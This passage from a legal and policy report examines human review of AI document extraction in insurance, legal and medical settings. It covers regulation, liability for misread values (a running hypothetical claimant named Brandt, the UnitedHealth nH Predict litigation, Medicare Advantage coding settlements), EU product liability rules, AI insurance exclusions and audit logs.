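One of the opinion's examples closely resembles contract extraction. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set by comparing its summaries with the contracts. This is sensible, but the opinion gives no sample size or acceptable error rate. If a lawyer checked 30 contracts and found no errors, as many as 10% of the rest could still contain one.

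Regulators generally don't treat record-reading software as a medical device if it only handles administrative work. American law excludes claims and billing software from the definition of a device, along with software that stores, converts or displays medical data. It also excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That condition encourages developers to show their sources, though they can instead accept regulation of their software as a device.

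EU guidance similarly separates software that stores or searches records from software that processes data for a patient's diagnosis or treatment. British practice shows that classifying software as a medical device may add little protection. Nolan reported that Annie, the tool behind the false diabetes diagnosis, was registered as a Class I device, the lowest-risk category. Manufacturers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance, and no outside body tests the product first.

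### Time, sources and error rates

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum error rate, and none requires anyone to measure the reviewers' catch rate:

| Rule | Does it reach the reading of documents? | Must the reviewer see the source? | Is there an accuracy test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Often exempt | Not explicitly | Yes, but with no set minimum |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly, if the extracted data largely decides the case | No | No |
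| California's SB 1120 | Partly | Must consider the clinical history | Periodic review of performance |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Partly | Must consider the clinical notes | No |
| Commissioners' model bulletin | Yes | No | Testing, with no set error rate |
| Formal Opinion 512 | Yes | Depends on the task | Suggests checking a sample |

A minimum review time would at least prevent the most cursory approvals. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case when refusing claims in bulk, too little time to read a discharge summary. But a clerk can wait for a timer to run out without reading the document, and participants in the emissions experiment spent about as long on the values they misjudged as on those they judged correctly.

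Access to the source would probably help more and would be easier to enforce. An inspector could check a sample of claims to see whether the screen links each value that decided the claim to the page it came from. Software could also record whether the reviewer opened that page. This wouldn't prove that the reviewer read it, but it would identify the claims in which nobody could have noticed a missing line.

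### Whether to mandate review

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. People can't reliably perform the checks the policies expect of them, yet the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look safe and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then submit the plan to public review.

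Much of the evidence on extraction supports this criticism, including the errors that reviewers missed in the emissions experiment and at the VA. The concern about false reassurance is also justified, since both the European exemption and the commissioners' bulletin let other safeguards be reduced when a human check is expected. After the false diabetes diagnosis, an NHS spokesperson blamed a one-off human error.

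Green's argument is weaker for simple fields. The policies in the survey apply largely to algorithms that predict or recommend, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A reviewer can't look up the right answer to a prediction, but a clerk can check Brandt's monthly benefit against the policy schedule in a few seconds. Reviewers catch most simple misreadings under good conditions, so requiring clerks to check the fields that decide a claim could prevent many wrong decisions, provided they rarely change correct values.

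Other scholars accept that human overseers often fail but still see a place for them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) argues that the law should treat overseers as fallible and subject them to further checks, as democracies do with officials. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price call on lawmakers to specify which role a human is supposed to play. Besides correcting errors, a person may explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the people affected with dignity.

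This is a good answer to the claim that human involvement is pointless if reviewers miss errors, but it doesn't help reviewers catch more of them. A considerate examiner who explains a refusal based on the wrong start date has still refused a valid claim. The examiner may help Brandt most after the refusal, when Brandt sends in his policy schedule and someone has the authority to reopen the file. That doesn't help a patient who never learns that software missed a note.

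Lawmakers could also combine mandatory review with Green's demand for evidence by requiring insurers to show reviewers the source of every deciding value and to report how many planted errors the reviewers catch. Insurers might plant easy errors to improve their results, so a regulator would have to specify the mix of errors, perhaps based on those found in audits. Cost is a more serious objection for small insurers. The test described earlier requires checking about 27,000 values, or about 4,500 claims if clerks check only the six deciding fields.

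## Who is liable when extraction fails

None of the rules on human review sets a maximum error rate, so the question of who pays for a misread value usually comes up afterwards, in a lawsuit. Suppose the software reads Brandt's policy start date as 1 July 2026 instead of 1 July 2025, because a broker forwarded the policy schedule as a crooked scan in which two columns run together. An examiner signs the refusal without opening the schedule, and Brandt loses $38,400 in the first year. Under American law he could consider suing any of four parties:

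| Defendant | Legal basis | What Brandt must prove | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Breach of contract, bad faith | He had cover and the insurer didn't pay; for bad faith, that it had no reasonable basis and knew or didn't care | The claim was open to reasonable dispute |
| Examiner | Negligence | The examiner personally owed him a duty of care | Only the employer owed that duty |
| Software vendor | Negligence or product liability | A defect, and a duty to someone who isn't a customer | The loss is purely financial, and the insurer agreed to check the output |
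| Broker | Negligence | A careless scan caused the refusal | The insurer issued the policy and had the right date all along |

### The insurer

The insurer is the best party to sue because it promised to pay. A claim for breach of contract doesn't depend on whether a model or a clerk misread the date, or on whether anyone was careless. Suing is risky for Brandt, though, because the insurer's lawyers would reread his documents and might find the physiotherapy that the software missed.

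Bad faith is harder to prove but can bring damages beyond the unpaid benefit. Many states use a test like the one in *Anderson v. Continental Insurance*, a 1978 Wisconsin case. The claimant must show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing and knew this or recklessly disregarded it. One honest misreading probably wouldn't be enough. Brandt's case would be much stronger if he had sent his own copy of the schedule and the insurer had still refused, or if its audits had shown that the software often got start dates wrong. Because audit findings can be used against them, insurers have a reason not to audit, although a court might also consider it reckless never to check.

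If Brandt's employer had provided the policy, he would probably have no bad-faith claim. The Supreme Court held in *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987) that ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, displaces such claims. Brandt could recover the benefit and perhaps his legal fees, so the insurer would pay little more than it already owed. But ERISA's regulations would give him a right to copies of the documents generated while the insurer was deciding his claim, probably including the 40 extracted values.

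Suing whoever supplied a bad scan is rarely worthwhile. If a hospital's scanner skips a page about physiotherapy, the insurer bears the loss, and the hospital may owe the insurer no duty. A patient whose clinic sends an incomplete file for prior authorization has a better case against the clinic, because the clinic owes the patient a duty of care. But the clinic can argue that the insurer should have noticed that page 3 of 3 was missing.

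### What claimants may see

Brandt might never learn why the insurer had the wrong date, since the evidence is in the insurer's files. The most informative case on access to such evidence is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which patients and families brought in 2023 over refusals of care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool at issue, nH Predict, as estimating a patient's length of stay and needs on discharge. The case indicates what a court may let claimants see, but it sets no standard for misreadings because nH Predict doesn't extract data from documents.

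Most of the claims against UnitedHealth failed in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). They survived because UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth maintains that only physicians refuse care and that they don't rely on the AI tool to do so.

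This is a fragile basis for liability, since an insurer could avoid similar claims by promising less, but it could still help people like Brandt. If an insurer promises in its policy booklet that staff will review every document, and nobody opened the schedule, the insurer may have broken that promise however accurate the software was.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how the tool was built and used. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about the tool's design, goals, approval and expected benefits, all documents analysing or discussing the tool, and records of its oversight by an internal AI review board. UnitedHealth also had to disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. Some of the material goes back to 2017, so that the claimants can compare practices before and after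 the tool was introduced. The company could withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in refusing care to 300 members of the proposed class.

A similar order against Brandt's insurer would probably cover its error audits, the reasons for its confidence threshold and the number of claims it expected examiners to decide each day, which would be more useful to him than source code. The plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case couldn't see elusion estimates, but LinkedIn had used AI only to search for evidence, whereas the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is about its use of the tool.

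No court has decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. The claimants want compensation for overpaid premiums, arguing that a policy under which software replaces physicians is worth less than the one they bought. On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence, which Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) identifies as the filed-rate doctrine. This doctrine generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the deadline for requesting class certification was 31 December 2026, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September the court moved one deadline and told the parties to propose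 new dates for others, so class certification and trial may both be delayed.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) traces the widely quoted 90% error rate for nH Predict to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed but that only about 0.2% of patients did. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90% may be much higher than the error rate among the other 99,800 refusals. An insurer still can't assume those refusals were correct, because some patients will have been too ill to appeal.

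### Lawyers' signatures

Lawyers can be personally liable for what they sign, which is rarely true of claims examiners. Under Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a response to a discovery request certifies that it complies with the rules, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must sanction the lawyer, the client or both. A missing document doesn't prove a breach by itself, because the search only has to be reasonable. A lawyer who relied on a model can therefore defend the search with the prompts, the test results and the elusion sample, but has little evidence to offer if they ran no tests.

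In *Qualcomm v. Broadcom*, a patent case that predates language models, Qualcomm failed to hand over more than 46,000 relevant documents. In 2008 a magistrate judge ordered the company to pay about $8.5 million and referred six of its outside lawyers to the California bar. Two years later, after the lawyers had given their side, she withdrew the sanctions against them because they hadn't acted in bad faith, but Qualcomm still had to pay.

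Software can also make the opposite error and disclose a privileged document. Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence preserves the privilege if the disclosure was a mistake and the party both took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. Under the official notes to the rule, screening by advanced software may count as reasonable steps.

In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), decided shortly before Rule 502 took effect, the defendants used keywords to screen for privileged documents and mistakenly handed over 165 of them. They lost the privilege, partly because they hadn't tested the search by sampling its results. Lawyers can reduce the risk of losing privilege by asking the judge early for an order under Rule 502(d), which can preserve it however careful the review was.

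In contract review, the client is the likely claimant. If a law firm acting for the buyer of a business misses a clause that lets the landlord end the lease on the main warehouse, the buyer can sue for professional negligence. The buyer must show that a competent lawyer would have found the clause and that it would then have paid less, renegotiated or withdrawn. The firm's best defence is usually an engagement letter in which the client agreed to a review by software and sampling.

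### False medical records

A malpractice claim requires proof that a clinician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this harmed the patient. Suppose a doctor had read the false diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in the London man's record and prescribed a drug that made him ill. The doctor would argue that clinicians have to rely on the record, since nobody can re-diagnose every patient at every visit. This defence is good when an entry looks ordinary, but weaker when the same record has no blood test to support the diagnosis, or places the hospital in "Health City". In fact, the man suffered no physical harm, so he would have trouble proving malpractice.

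The GP practice that saved the false summary would be a more natural defendant than the doctor who relied on it. The patient could also claim under European or British data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but would still have to prove the breach and the damage.

Some extraction errors earn money for the organisation that makes them. Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans more for sicker members, based on their diagnosis codes, so plans have coders search patients' charts for diagnoses that doctors didn't report. In March 2026 the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle allegations about such codes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Aetna Agrees to $118 Million Settlement in Medicare Fraud Suit* (2026), the government alleged that Aetna used chart reviews to add diagnoses that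 raised its payments but failed to withdraw inaccurate ones.

The government sued under the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for federal money and allows triple damages. It must prove that the organisation acted knowingly, which includes reckless disregard for the truth. The usual defence is an honest mistake or a reasonable difference of medical opinion, but this is weak when the record contradicts itself. HMP Global Learning Network reports that $11.5 million of Aetna's settlement concerned diagnoses of morbid obesity in patients whose recorded body mass index didn't fit the diagnosis. A rule comparing the two fields would have flagged them.

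Other settlements have been much larger. Kaiser Permanente affiliates agreed to pay $556 million in January 2026, which was then the largest such settlement by a Medicare Advantage organisation, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. A Florida provider group agreed to pay $541.5 million in August, according to Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* (2026). Settlements resolve allegations without a trial, and none of these is known to have involved a misreading by AI. But a model can search every chart for missed diagnoses at little cost. An organisation that uses one only to add codes, and never to check those it has already submitted, would be repeating the conduct alleged against Aetna.

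### What vendors agree to pay

Vendors limit their liability by contract, commonly by capping it at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose Brandt's insurer pays $50,000 a year for its software. If the software missed two exclusions like the one for Brandt's physiotherapy, and the insurer paid each claimant for a year, the insurer would lose $76,800 but could recover at most $50,000 from the vendor under such a cap.

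Many contracts also make the customer responsible for checking the output. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy, for example, required a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in insurance claims processing before they reached consumers. Such clauses are sensible safety measures, but they also let a vendor argue that the customer's poor review caused the loss. If good reviewers catch 77% of errors, the customer pays for the other 23% even when its staff worked as well as people can.

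The EU's new rules on defective products limit such arguments, but only for some kinds of harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and counts software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. It covers products first sold or put into use from 9 December 2026, a start date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier. Software already on the market before then generally stays under the older rules.

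Injured people must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once a claim is plausible, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it doesn't comply. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving, for example, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

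A manufacturer can't contract out of its liability to an injured person. Another person's mistake doesn't reduce that liability either, so a vendor whose software misread a dose couldn't lower a patient's compensation by blaming the nurse who missed the error. The European Union adds in the directive's recitals that warnings don't make a defective product safe, and that manufacturers should expect some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A court could reasonably apply the same reasoning to a reviewer who loses concentration after confirming 400 correct values in a row.

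But the directive wouldn't help Brandt even if he lived in the EU. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. A refused benefit is a purely financial loss, which the recitals exclude along with privacy breaches and discrimination. A false entry in a doctor's records would probably not count as corrupted data, because doctors use those records professionally. Most harm from misread insurance and legal documents therefore falls outside the directive. A patient injured by a misread dose, however, could recover medical costs and lost income.

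### Insurance against AI errors

A company's insurance may not cover its liability for a misread value. In January 2026 ISO, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A vision-language model that writes out field values almost certainly fits. An older OCR program might not, so two vendors whose products made the same mistake could have different coverage.

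These three exclusions matter mainly for physical injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A wrong refusal or a missed clause more often leads to a claim on errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. The insurer Berkley has a much broader "absolute" exclusion for that kind of policy. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it applies to any use of AI by the policyholder, and even to a failure to spot someone else's AI-generated content. A law firm with this exclusion could be insured if a junior lawyer missed a lease clause, but uninsured if the clause was missed after software did the first reading.

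Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt such exclusions. A lawyer quoted in the article expects rapid adoption, but she thinks some insurers will cover AI risks for an extra premium. Such coverage could improve extraction, because an insurer that prices the risk has reason to ask for error rates. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an AI error as it would any other.

### A duty of accuracy for firms that compile records

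In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already imposes a duty of accuracy on one group of companies that turn records into data about people. Firms that compile reports used to judge eligibility for credit, jobs or insurance must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". People can see their files and dispute errors, which the firm must usually investigate within 30 days. They can sue for their losses if the firm was negligent, and for fixed sums and punitive damages if it broke the law wilfully.

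This differs from most of the liability described so far because the firm owes the duty directly to the person in the record, without any contract between them. The firm must have reasonable procedures but does not have to guarantee accuracy, so it can defend itself after an error by showing that it tested its process well.

In the leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked innocent customers as potential matches. The Supreme Court let 1,853 people sue over the inaccuracy because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 class members had the same false alert in their files but couldn't sue over it because nobody outside the company had seen it.

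The Act would probably not cover the software that reads Brandt's claim, because the insurer is processing its own file on an existing policy. It does cover MIB, a company that keeps coded medical information about people who apply for individual life, health or disability insurance. If an insurer's software read "type 2 diabetes" in a false record and reported the code to MIB, the applicant could dispute it with MIB. Extending a similar duty to vendors of extraction software would let people like Brandt hold the vendor responsible for the misreading itself. It would also make error audits, which can now be evidence against an insurer, a vendor's best defence.

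### Whether the reviewer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. She takes the term from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. In her account, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the criticism fell on the pilots, though years of automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at that altitude.

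Her thesis explains who gets blamed better than who pays. The NHS blamed one person for the false diabetes diagnosis. But employers usually pay for their employees' mistakes, so Brandt would sue the insurer, not the examiner. In *Qualcomm*, the company paid and the lawyers eventually escaped sanctions, though only after two years under suspicion. Senior people can also be liable. ABC News' *In Settling Fraud Case, N.Y. Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay* (2024) reports that an insurer and the chief executive of its medical analytics arm agreed to pay up to $100 million between them.

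The thesis fits vendor contracts rather well if an organisation can count as the "nearest human". When a contract caps the vendor's liability and requires the customer to review the output, the customer bears most of the loss from errors it couldn't realistically have caught. Doctors are the most exposed individuals because patients can sue them by name.

Defenders of personal responsibility can reply that people check more carefully when their name is on the result. The drafters of Rule 26(g) wanted the signature to make lawyers "stop and think". *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some experimental support. In a simulated flight task with an automated aid, people who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. The effect on document review is uncertain, because simulated flight is very different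 from claims work and the small bonus for accuracy in the emissions experiment made no meaningful difference.

Accountability can make a reviewer more attentive, but it can't supply a missing page or a definition the reviewer never learned. It is reasonable to hold an examiner responsible for a monthly benefit if the screen shows it beside its source and the examiner has enough time to compare the two. If the screen shows only "null" for earlier treatment, the examiner's signature records who approved the entry but doesn't make an error less likely. An insurer could have examiners sign for the fields they checked, and a named manager sign for the choice of software, the confidence threshold and the time allowed per claim. The Aetna case suggests that rewarding whistleblowers could also help keep review honest. According to the US Department of Justice, the whistleblower had audited the company's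 coding and will receive about $2 million of the settlement.

### Logs that make an error traceable

To assign responsibility fairly, someone has to reconstruct what happened to the value. For Brandt's policy start date, a useful log might look like this:

| Entry | What the log records | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Image of the schedule as received, with the words the software read | Whether the scan was legible |
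| Value | 1 July 2026, unchanged by review | Whether the software or a person introduced the error |
| Version | The model, prompt and schema in use that day | Which other claims may have the same error |
| Confidence | 0.97, with a threshold of 0.90 | Why nobody was asked to check the field |
| Reviewer | None for this field; one examiner signed the decision | Who was responsible for checking it |
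| Time spent | Four minutes on the claim; schedule never opened | Whether the examiner could have seen the error |

This log suggests that the software was at fault for reading the wrong column, and the insurer for letting a deciding field pass on its confidence score. It doesn't show how much the examiner was to blame. If other examiners routinely open the schedule, this one was probably careless. If almost none do, and the insurer expects 100 decisions a day, examiners have only four minutes for each decision and the workload is to blame.

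The log has to keep the software's original value even after a reviewer changes it, or nobody can tell whether the software or the reviewer was wrong. Omissions need different entries because a null value has no source text to link to. For the missed physiotherapy, the log should record how many pages arrived, how many the document was supposed to have, and which ones the software read. The problem was the scan if page 3 never arrived, and the extraction if the software read that page.

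Time records call for caution because they can show that a reviewer had no chance to check, but not that the reviewer checked well. If managers use the records to discipline reviewers for being slow or fast, reviewers will also learn to leave a page open while they do something else.

Organisations may prefer not to keep such detailed evidence against themselves, and the law only partly discourages this. The AI Act's high-risk rules will require organisations to keep some logs for at least six months, but many extraction tools will be exempt. Six months is also short, because people injured by a defective product in the EU have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. American courts can penalise a party for losing electronic evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but not for failing to create a log.

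Claimants can't ask for a log if they don't suspect an error. The insurer could list the values that decided Brandt's claim in its refusal letter, along with the page each came from. He would probably spot the wrong start date as soon as he read the letter, and the insurer could correct it without a lawsuit.
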